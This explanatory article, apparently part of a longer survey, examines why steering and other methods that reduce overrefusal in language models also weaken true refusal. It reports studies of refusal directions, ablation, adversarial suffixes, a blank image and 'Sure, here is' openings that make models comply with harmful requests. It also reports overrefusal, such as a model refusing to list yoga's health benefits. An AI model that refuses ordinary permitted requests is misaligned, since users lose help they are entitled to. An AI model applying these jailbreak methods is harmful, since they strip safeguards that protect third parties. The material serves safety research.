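# Why Techniques That Reduce Overrefusal Often Double as Jailbreaks

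## Two kinds of refusal error and how they are measured

Developers make a chat assistant by training a language model further to respond to people's requests. As part of this training, they collect requests that the assistant should refuse, such as requests for help breaking into other people's accounts, and reward the model for refusing them. This training is never exact, so the finished assistant refuses some requests it should answer and answers some it should refuse.

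Overrefusal, which some papers call false refusal or exaggerated safety, is the refusal of a request that a model could safely and usefully answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to the developers of the Llama, GPT and Gemini models, and one of the examples it quotes is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give a cruder example in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. They asked Llama 2, a model from 2023, how to kill the lights in a room, and it refused on the ground that it should not encourage "harmful or violent activities". Models no longer make that particular mistake, but the question is a typical borderline prompt, meaning a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one.

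The opposite error is compliance with a harmful request. Suppose a user asks for a program that cracks other people's passwords and the model refuses. Refusing a request that is in fact harmful is a true refusal. If the user then repeats the request inside a role-play and the model writes the program, the role-play is a jailbreak, meaning any input or change to a model that makes it comply with harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can be as simple as a blank image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested open models that accept images as well as text. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests sent as text alone, but 29.3% when a blank white image was added.

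Developers want to keep both errors low because both do harm, though to different people. Overrefusal hurts biologists and security engineers whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, while harmful compliance mostly hurts third parties. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The company was more cautious about hacking. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects the cybersecurity filters to raise more false alarms than those on its Claude Opus 5 model, and explains that Fable 5.1's greater skill at such work called for "a wider safety margin". These filters are separate programs around the model,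 but they can make the same two errors.

A model can avoid all harmful compliance by refusing every request, or all overrefusal by refusing none, so any serious test has to score both errors.

### Counting refusals

The overrefusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it complies with, whether or not an attack is used. Anthropic measures both on single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 5.33% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones when tested without its production filters or a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). With claude.ai's system prompt, harmful help fell to 0.47% and overrefusal rose to 0.34%.

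These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. Zhang and colleagues used 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench that sound risky, and the open models they tested refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them in text form. Comparing those figures with Anthropic's reveals little about the models, because the prompts differ in difficulty.

Measuring refusal errors also requires deciding whether each reply is a refusal. The simplest method is keyword matching, in which a script counts every reply that opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or a similar phrase. Cui and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4's verdicts on samples from two models and found discrepancies of 2.4% and 1.2%. Keyword matching works as long as refusals follow a template. It fails on base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes,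 do not reliably produce the stock phrases.

The usual alternative is a model judge, a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. The OR-Bench rubric, which several later papers borrow, has three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. Both direct and indirect refusals count as refusals. Judges using this rubric agree well with one another. Zhang and colleagues found that two judges agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 answers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports 95.2% agreement, although one judge was itself affected by overrefusal, because its safety restrictions blocked some of its verdicts.

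Two judge models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted replies into six kinds, including requests for clarification and "safe help", where the model offers a limited or safer alternative. One human rater checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 72, and most of the disagreements were about safe help. The results therefore depend heavily on how a researcher classifies partial refusals. For part of its scoring, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a judge grade severity from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, with a separate grade for replies that hedge or help only in part.

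Attack success and overrefusal need different measuring tools, a judge of harm for the first and a detector of refusals for the second. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* scores attacks with LlamaGuard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and scores overrefusal with keyword matching. The paper points out that a refusal to explain how to kill a computer process is safe text, so a harm classifier would pass it and miss the overrefusal. A refusal detector can also miss harm. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then gave details of how to make an injection safer. A keyword script would probably count that reply as a refusal, whereas Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such replies as harmful.

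### Activations, directions and steering

Error rates measure a model's behavior, but many methods that reduce overrefusal work on its internal computations. A few ideas are enough to understand these methods.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, typically thousands, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses these numbers to compute an adjustment, which it adds to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the model's activations at that point. The list can be pictured as a point in space, with one coordinate for each number.

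A model tends to represent similar inputs with similar lists of numbers, which gives researchers a simple way to look for a concept. If each list had only two numbers, favourable film reviews might average (5, 2) and unfavourable ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), an arrow along the first coordinate. Scaled to length one, it is (1, 0). This arrow is called a direction, and the method of finding it is called the difference of means. A new review at (3, 6) would score 3 along the direction, midway between the two groups' average scores of 5 and 1. In a real model the arrow has thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

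Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. Adding twice the direction to the review at (3, 6) moves it to (5, 6), and later layers then process it as a favourable review. Removing the direction, called ablation, sets the review's score along it to zero and moves the review to (0, 6). Neither change affects the second number. The method is attractive because, if the direction isolates one concept, steering doesn't disturb the rest of the model's work.

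*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions that matter for refusal, both found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The comparison at the last token of the user's instruction gives a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. The comparison a few tokens later, where the model is about to reply, gives a refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering along a single refusal direction could switch refusal on or off in the models of that time.

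A direction computed as a difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts on average, so if the harmful prompts are also blunter or contain more violent words, the direction will reflect those differences too. For any method that uses such a direction, it also matters which prompts the intervention affects. A global intervention applies to every prompt alike, while an input-dependent one depends on what the prompt appears to be, for instance by steering only those that look harmless.

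### Threshold, separation and safety margin

Suppose a model scores every prompt for apparent harm and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The separation is the distance between the scores of a typical harmful prompt and a typical borderline prompt. A developer can reduce overrefusal by raising the threshold, so that the model accepts prompts with more apparent harm, or by widening the separation, so that the model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt better. A test that contains only harmless prompts may not show which change the developer made.

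In a hypothetical example, scores for borderline prompts and harmful prompts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 0 and 2, respectively. If the model refuses prompts that score above a threshold of 1, it refuses 15.9% of borderline prompts and complies with 15.9% of harmful ones.

Raising the threshold to 1.5 reduces overrefusal to 6.7% but increases harmful compliance to 30.9%. This trades one error for the other without making the model any better at recognising harm. Better training might instead raise the average score of harmful requests to 3. With the threshold still at 1.5, overrefusal would stay at 6.7% and harmful compliance would also be 6.7%.

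Then an attacker arrives with a jailbreak that lowers the score of every harmful prompt by 1.

| Threshold | Separation | Overrefusal | Harmful compliance | Average safety margin | Harmful compliance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 30.9% |

The safety margin explains the last column. It is how far a harmful prompt lies above the threshold, and therefore how far an attack must shift it. In the first row the average margin is 1, so an attack of size 1 reduces it to zero and leaves half of the harmful prompts below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts the average margin to 0.5 even before an attack. Widening the separation to 3 raises the average margin to 1.5, and the same attack reduces it to 0.5.

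The simplest way a fix for overrefusal can double as a jailbreak is by raising the refusal threshold. Raising it by 1 lets through exactly the same harmful prompts as an attack that lowers every harmful score by 1. If the developer of the first model raised its threshold from 1 to 2, overrefusal would fall to 2.3%, an excellent result on a benchmark of harmless prompts, but harmful compliance would reach 50% even without an attacker.

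Whether wider separation protects a model depends on where the developer sets the threshold. With a separation of 3 and a threshold of 2, overrefusal is again 2.3%, but the margin is back at 1 and the attack again succeeds half the time. This is still better than the first row, which has the same resistance to attack but about seven times the overrefusal.

A low rate of harmful compliance also doesn't prove a wide margin, because the rate depends on the spread of the scores too. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average only 0.8 above the threshold. Without an attack, the model complies with 5.5% of these prompts, a lower rate than any in the table. The same attack raises the rate to 65.5%. A test with plain harmful requests would rank this model first, so detecting its weakness requires a test that includes attacks.

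Researchers cannot see a harm score directly in a model's replies, but signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, recovers the two quantities from the error rates. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations of the bell curve, so that z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1. Then

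d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

d′ is the separation, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups; a lower c means more refusal. In the first row of the table, H is 84.1% and F is 15.9%, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. The second row gives d′ = 2 and c = 0.5, which correctly shows that only the threshold moved. The third gives d′ = 3 and c = 0. The second and third rows have the same F, so F alone can't distinguish them.

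Real interventions often move the threshold, as in the second row. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. Every model had a lower c when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering (0.302 against 0.553 on average). More precise instructions, with a rule for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. The study tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open models. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with their blank image. It clearly moved the threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, towards more refusal in ten and towards less in seven. In all 14 settings where refusal clearly changed for both harmless and harmful requests, it changed in the same direction for both.

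Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 5 fit this pattern. The claude.ai system prompt cut harmful compliance from 3.66% to 1.46% and raised overrefusal from 0.09% to 0.47%. The formulas give a separation of about 4.9 without the system prompt and 4.8 with it, while c falls from about 0.67 to 0.21. The estimate is rough because Anthropic counts safe redirection along with refusal for harmful requests, and because rates this close to zero fall in the tails of the bell curve, where the result depends most on the assumption of normality.

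Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that a model might recognise harm perfectly well and still answer. The formulas also assume one score and one threshold, and whether a language model has anything like these is an empirical question.

The question is whether overrefusal and harmful compliance depend on a single decision boundary, so that reducing one must increase the other. Four answers have been proposed. The first is that a single internal control determines both errors, so weakening it to reduce refusals of harmless prompts also reduces refusals of harmful ones. The second is that models judge harm and decide whether to refuse through separable processes, so a developer could correct the decision without damaging the judgement. The third is that training ties refusal to surface cues such as alarming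 words, so models refuse harmless prompts that contain the cues and answer harmful prompts that don't. The fourth is that the hardest prompts lack the facts needed to decide whether to answer, such as who is asking and why, so no boundary based on prompts alone can classify them all correctly.

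## The view that one internal control sets both errors

If a single control sets both errors, a developer who loosens it for the shopkeeper asking about shoplifting methods also loosens it for the shoplifter. The best-known evidence for such a control comes from older models, released in 2023 and 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge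 and mathematics, so it had not damaged the models' general abilities.

Arditi and colleagues also measured a model's activations during a jailbreak that works through the prompt alone. The attacker appends an adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish, to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, but if the result holds generally, a prompt attack and a fix that turns down the refusal direction act on the same quantity.

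The authors warned that their findings might not apply to larger or later models. They named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents, which could equally be "harm" or "danger".

### Why shifting every score moves the threshold

A little algebra makes the view precise. Let h be the list of a prompt's activations at some layer, and let w be a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score, w·h. Suppose the model refuses when this score exceeds a threshold t.

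A global steering method adds the same vector to every prompt's activations. Call the vector v and its strength α. The new score is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

The last term does not contain h, so every prompt's score moves by the same amount. The steered model refuses when w·h exceeds t − α(w·v), as an unsteered model with that threshold would. In the earlier worked example, a vector that lowers every score by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5, and the separation stays at 2 however strong the steering is.

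A steering vector v affects the score only through the product w·v. If w is (1, 1), then adding (1, 0) and adding (0, 1) both raise every score by 1, although the two vectors are at right angles. So a model with one linear score should respond the same way to many different steering vectors, once they are scaled to have the same w·v.

Ablation is more drastic because it lowers the highest scores the most. If the ablated direction coincides with w, every prompt scores zero. The score then no longer distinguishes between prompts, and a model with a threshold above zero answers all of them.

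This algebra is exact only if the score is linear and the later layers use no other information about the prompt. Real layers are not linear, so experiments have to measure how closely a model follows it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind, though its title seems to suggest the opposing view. The paper computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Four cover requests that call for something other than a straight answer: incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer, requests beyond a text model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. The last category comes from XSTest, a benchmark of overrefusal.

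They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly coincided, at 0.92, while those for XSTest and incomplete questions were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Directions computed from fresh samples of prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

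They then steered three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, towards refusal along each direction. The test set had 200 prompts in four pools of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. The unsteered model therefore handles half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones correctly.

At the strengths used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Most directions had a similar effect on the other two models. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, the models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly, because nearly every extra correct refusal came with an extra wrong one.

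This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two directions will look alike once the model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues also report results for weaker steering, where the directions differ more. The table gives the percentages of prompts that Gemma refused under five of these directions.

| Category behind the direction | Harmful, moderate steering | Harmless, moderate steering | Harmful, strongest steering | Harmless, strongest steering |
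|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 100% | 97% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% | 38% | 98% | 88% |
| XSTest | 95% | 65% | 100% | 98% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Under moderate steering, two directions both produced 95% refusal of harmful prompts, but one refused 38% of harmless prompts and the other 65%. A strict single-threshold model would predict the same overrefusal for both. With only 100 prompts of each kind, some of the 27-point gap may be noise, but probably not all of it.

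The same data allow a rough check of whether steering changes the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. When steered along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, Gemma refused 89% of harmful and 22% of harmless prompts at the weakest strength, and 95% and 69% two steps up. The separation (d′) was 2.0 at the weaker setting and 1.1 at the stronger. If steering had only moved the threshold, refusal of harmful prompts would have risen to about 99%. The shortfall is only about four prompts, so a moving threshold is a fair approximation for this direction, though steering probably reduced the separation somewhat too.

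These figures call for caution because at the weakest strength Gemma refused between 20% and 29% of the harmless prompts, although unsteered it should refuse 50%. A push towards refusal that only moved a threshold would not lower overrefusal. A more likely explanation is that the 50% baseline is wrong, since in the equivalent run for Llama 3 the unsteered model refused 26% of the harmless prompts instead of the expected half.

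The directions do clearly change how the model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for incomplete questions, it mostly replied that it did not understand. With the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI. In one experiment, they rewrote the safety prompts used to build a direction as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the topics the same. Steering with the rebuilt direction raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50, although two of the six rewrites they tried had no such effect.

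### Removing the safety direction

Joad and colleagues also ablated a direction derived from safety prompts. For each category they used 47 prompts that Gemma normally refuses and 47 harmless ones that it normally answers. After the ablation, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and the other two models refused at most 11% of them. Refusals in the four categories unrelated to safety persisted more often, with Gemma still refusing between 34% and 45% of the prompts it normally refuses. This makes sense, since a model can decline a request to transcribe a recording it cannot hear without any notion of harm.

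Overrefusal after ablation was between 0% and 4% in all three models. However, the harmless prompts were ones that Gemma already answered, so Gemma had no overrefusal to reduce. The collapse of true refusal is solid evidence, but the near-zero overrefusal shows only that ablation created no new refusals.

The effect of ablation also depended heavily on the direction. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions computed from a single category each reversed fewer than 5% of all refusals when ablated. Ablating the best general-purpose direction in each model reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%. Each category's direction therefore seems to capture only part of whatever produces refusal.

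Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the directions share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of content, so the sum is easier to interpret than the raw activations. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features at each of three layers.

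Between 878 and 893 of those features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The rest were more specialised. For example, one that recurred across datasets responded to requests for disinformation, while another appeared only for unsupported requests and responded to requests for drawings. Steering along an average of just ten refusal features again raised refusal and overrefusal together, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

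This suggests that directions at wide angles can act alike because they combine largely the same features in different proportions, with the shared features determining whether the model refuses and the others affecting what it says. But the set-up may exaggerate the overlap. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, so a feature that is rare in that pool could look like a refusal feature in all ten. The cutoff of 1,000 features is also generous, at a hundred times the number used for steering.

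### Making a model more helpful

Joad and colleagues pushed models towards refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) pushed them towards compliance instead. They computed a compliance direction from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a willing opening and a refusing one. They then added this direction to every prompt, as a well-meaning developer might do to reduce overrefusal.

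In Llama 3 8B, refusals of plain harmless requests fell from 2% to 0% of 100 prompts. Compliance with harmful requests, made directly, without any attack, rose from 2% to 38.5% of 400 prompts.

A moving threshold predicts this seemingly absurd exchange. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as a request to punctuate a sentence, and nearly all of them already lay far below the threshold. On the bell-curve assumption, the rise in harmful compliance corresponds to a shift of 1.76 standard deviations. The same shift would reduce refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to less than 0.01%, which would show up as zero in a sample of 100.

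For the other models, the comparison can be made with a second set of harmful requests, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The last two columns give each change in standard deviations. If steering only moved a threshold, the two columns would match.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Shift, from harmless | Shift, from harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 85% → 79% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
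| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 25% → 11% | cannot be computed | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 85% → 53% | 1.41 | 0.96 |

The two changes are close in size for Llama 2, but in Gemma the steering increased compliance with harmless requests somewhat more than it reduced refusal of harmful ones. These figures are uncertain because the samples are small and the results depend on the judge. According to a different judge, steering cut Llama 3's refusal of harmful requests from 86% to 30%. Both judges found that refusal of harmful requests fell in all three models, but they differed widely on how much.

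Xiong and colleagues also steered the models towards answering in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Although JSON has nothing to do with safety, Llama 2's compliance with direct harmful requests rose from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama 2, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. In the algebra, any vector v moves the threshold if the product w·v is not zero, even if v has nothing to do with refusal.

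### The first few words

Why should a data format weaken refusal? Xiong and colleagues build on a hypothesis that Qi and colleagues put forward in 2024, which is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x therefore splits into two factors:

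P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens).

A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" almost always becomes a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" most naturally continues with an answer, even to a harmful request, because training did little to teach the model to break off a reply it has already begun. Compliance steering makes the willing opening more likely. JSON steering makes the reply more likely to open with a curly bracket, which also keeps it from opening with an apology.

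To test this, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful replies that another model had written and measured how much steering changed the token probabilities at each position. The change was greatest over the first few tokens and then settled at a lower level. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but for compliance steering it is partly a result of the method, because the researchers derived that direction from contrasting openings. They did not try steering only the opening tokens, which would have shown whether the early change is enough by itself.

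The hypothesis gives the single-control view a plausible mechanism. Whatever the model has worked out about a prompt, it must choose how to open its response, and harmless and harmful prompts go through the same choice. Any change that makes "Sure" a more likely opening for all prompts will then reduce refusals of both harmless and harmful ones.

Xiong and colleagues also offer the explanation that steering makes the model represent harmful prompts as harmless. They drew a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, with a line separating harmful from harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. These nearly equal figures are a problem for the explanation, because the two kinds of steering changed refusal by very different amounts. On SORRY-Bench, JSON steering lowered Llama 3's refusal of harmful requests by two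 or three percentage points, depending on the judge, and compliance steering lowered it by 14 or 56. Xiong and colleagues describe the map as only a qualitative illustration.

They also tried a safety-aware variant, computing the direction from 50 harmless instructions with willing openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals. With this variant, Llama 3 complied with 5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 4% without steering in that run and 36% with ordinary compliance steering. The rewriting attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 73% without steering and 93% with ordinary steering. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 1%. The variant is much safer than ordinary steering, but it also reduced these refusals by less, and a gain of one prompt in 100 is too small to show whether the new direction separates harmful from harmless requests better or just has a weaker effect.

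### Damage that appears only under attack

A steering strength that appears to fix overrefusal and leave true refusal intact in an ordinary evaluation can still make a model easier to jailbreak. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods against overrefusal to models with up to 8 billion parameters. All the methods reduced overrefusal and largely preserved refusal of plain harmful requests, but they substantially increased compliance when jailbreak text preceded the same requests. This happened even with versions designed to protect true refusal.

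The safety margin explains this pattern, because steering can reduce it with little visible effect until someone uses a jailbreak. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 above the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the model complies with 0.1% of them. Steering that lowers every score by 1 raises this to 2.3%, an increase that a test with 100 prompts could easily miss. A jailbreak that lowers every harmful score by 2 would succeed 15.9% of the time without steering and 50% of the time with it.

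### One decision with several inputs

None of this establishes that refusal has a single internal cause, because a strong push can override the model's judgment of a prompt. Suppose a model judged harm at one stage and chose its reply at a later one, as the separate harmfulness direction that Chua and colleagues describe would suggest. Pushing hard on the later stage would still make the model refuse everything, so the effects of 11 different pushes would still look alike.

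*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence that refusal occupies more than one dimension. The researchers searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of directions that lie between several perpendicular axes. Directions throughout the cones could switch refusal on or off, though the weakest ones in the larger cones worked poorly.

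Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. The researchers used a stricter test, so two directions counted as independent only if suppressing one did not change the activations along the other across layers. Several refusal directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, and suppressing four had a larger effect than suppressing the standard single direction.

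These findings rule out a single direction, but the model could still be making a single decision. It might add up several signals, such as violence, illegality and a suspicious tone, and refuse when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppressing any signal would lower the total and suppressing several would lower it further, which would fit the results in Gemma. Wollschläger and colleagues also caution that they optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

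Some refusal directions balance the two errors better than others, which is harder to reconcile with this view. Wollschläger and colleagues added refusal directions to Gemma 2 2B at various strengths and compared how often the model refused harmful requests and XSTest's harmless ones. Their optimised direction gave a trade-off at least as good as the standard direction's, and sometimes better. If one linear score set both errors, every direction would give the same trade-off. The comparison covers only one small model.

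Moving a threshold can never reduce both errors, so a fixed vector that did would refute the linear version of the view. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) came close to producing one. They adjusted a refusal vector until the model's activations resembled those of the refusal-steered model on harmful prompts and those of the unsteered model on harmless prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the adjusted vector on every prompt raised full answers to borderline prompts from 56.3% to 61.3% and cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 27.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut harmful compliance from 25.3% to 20.3% but also cut full answers from 43.7% to 41.0%.

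Even the Qwen result depends on what counts as a refusal. Outright refusals of borderline prompts rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, so the improvement came from partial answers becoming full ones. Each of the two main gains is about 16 prompts in a sample of about 320, and the evaluation on borderline prompts included no jailbreaks. The result is a hint that a uniform vector can do more than move a threshold. This is possible because later layers respond to the same addition differently for different prompts.

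The models in all these studies are small by current standards, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where the directions might diverge. For current frontier models, the evidence covers only behavior, not internal mechanisms. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 5 show that a system prompt moves the threshold with little change in separation, but they don't show how the model does this.

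The evidence that fits this view least well comes from the appendix to Joad and colleagues' paper. They computed one direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and another by comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones. If both kinds of refusal meant exceeding the same threshold on the same score, the two directions should be somewhat similar, but their cosine similarity was about 0.10. However, the direction for harmless refusals was less stable. Harmless prompts on either side of a threshold may also differ only slightly in score, so other differences between them could obscure the difference in score. If the two directions really are this different, overrefusal has its own component inside the model, which Wang and colleagues' method of removing a false-refusal vector depends on.

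## The view that judging harm and deciding to refuse are separable

A separate component for overrefusal would make sense if a model first judged whether a request was harmful and then decided, partly independently, how to reply. It could recognise the shopkeeper's question as harmless and refuse it anyway, or recognise a harmful request and still answer it. In both cases the reply would not follow from the judgement, so linking the two more strongly could reduce both errors.

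A simple calculation shows how. Let j be the harm that a model perceives in a prompt, and let its tendency to refuse be

r = j + e,

where e covers everything else that sways the reply, such as tone or format. Suppose j averages 0 for borderline prompts and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, while e is independent of j and averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.73. The variances add up (1 + 3 = 4), so r has a standard deviation of 2. If the model refuses when r exceeds 2, it gets 15.9% of each group wrong, as in the first row of the earlier table. Without e it would get only 2.3% of each group wrong.

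A jailbreak that lowers e by 2 would succeed half the time against the original model but would have no effect on a model without e. A jailbreak that lowers j by 2 would succeed half the time against either model. On this view, a stronger link between judgement and decision protects a model from attacks on its decision but not from attacks on its judgement.

### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two stages in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, open chat models from 2023 and 2024. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds a few tokens. The model has the full request available at both positions, so any difference between them reflects processing that happens in between. The added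 tokens seem to matter for refusal, since the models refused far fewer harmful requests without them.

A model that behaves correctly refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so only its errors can show whether a signal tracks harm or refusal. The researchers defined one cluster of activations from harmful prompts the model refused and another from harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to each of the model's errors, which were harmful prompts it answered and harmless prompts it refused.

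At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the model went on to answer lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it went on to refuse lay closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the input, the same prompts grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse. None of these prompts contained a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse a harmless request that it has internally judged to be harmless.

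They also raise the objection that the later token might still track harm, with the model's assessment becoming less accurate between the two positions. The model would then refuse a harmless prompt because it had reclassified the prompt as harmful, and the clusters would look the same. They had to intervene on the activations to rule this out.

### The reply inversion test

The researchers computed the harmfulness direction from the earlier token and the refusal direction from the later one, as Arditi and colleagues had done. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Steering harmless prompts along either direction made the models refuse, so the researchers could not tell the directions apart by refusal rates.

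Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request more harmful should move towards "Certainly", an agreeable word, while a model with a stronger tendency to refuse should move towards "No".

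For a request about making a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", and steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the unsteered model answered "Certainly". Steering either against the harmfulness direction or along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

The harmfulness result is good evidence for two signals, because a direction that merely triggered refusals should not produce "Certainly". The refusal result is weaker evidence. The researchers interpret the unchanged "No" about the cake as a sign that the model's judgement didn't change, but a push towards refusal would also favour the word "No". The bomb example supports this second reading, since it's hard to believe that a push towards refusal convinced the model that bombs are safe. In an online discussion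 of the paper, one of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may simply elicit refusal words, including "No", without representing a decision to decline. The refusal result therefore doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged.

### Reading the model's own judgement

If the harm signal persists when a model wrongly complies, developers can use it to detect harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally produced a low refusal signal, but some still produced a high harm signal. They report that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harm signal. Their detector, Latent Guard, labels a prompt by which cluster its activations at the last instruction token fall into.

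Latent Guard did best on the errors that this view emphasises. Persuasion jailbreaks present a harmful request with arguments for answering it. Latent Guard identified 75% of those used against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the separate safety classifier Llama Guard 3. It was also good at recognising harmless prompts that the model had refused.

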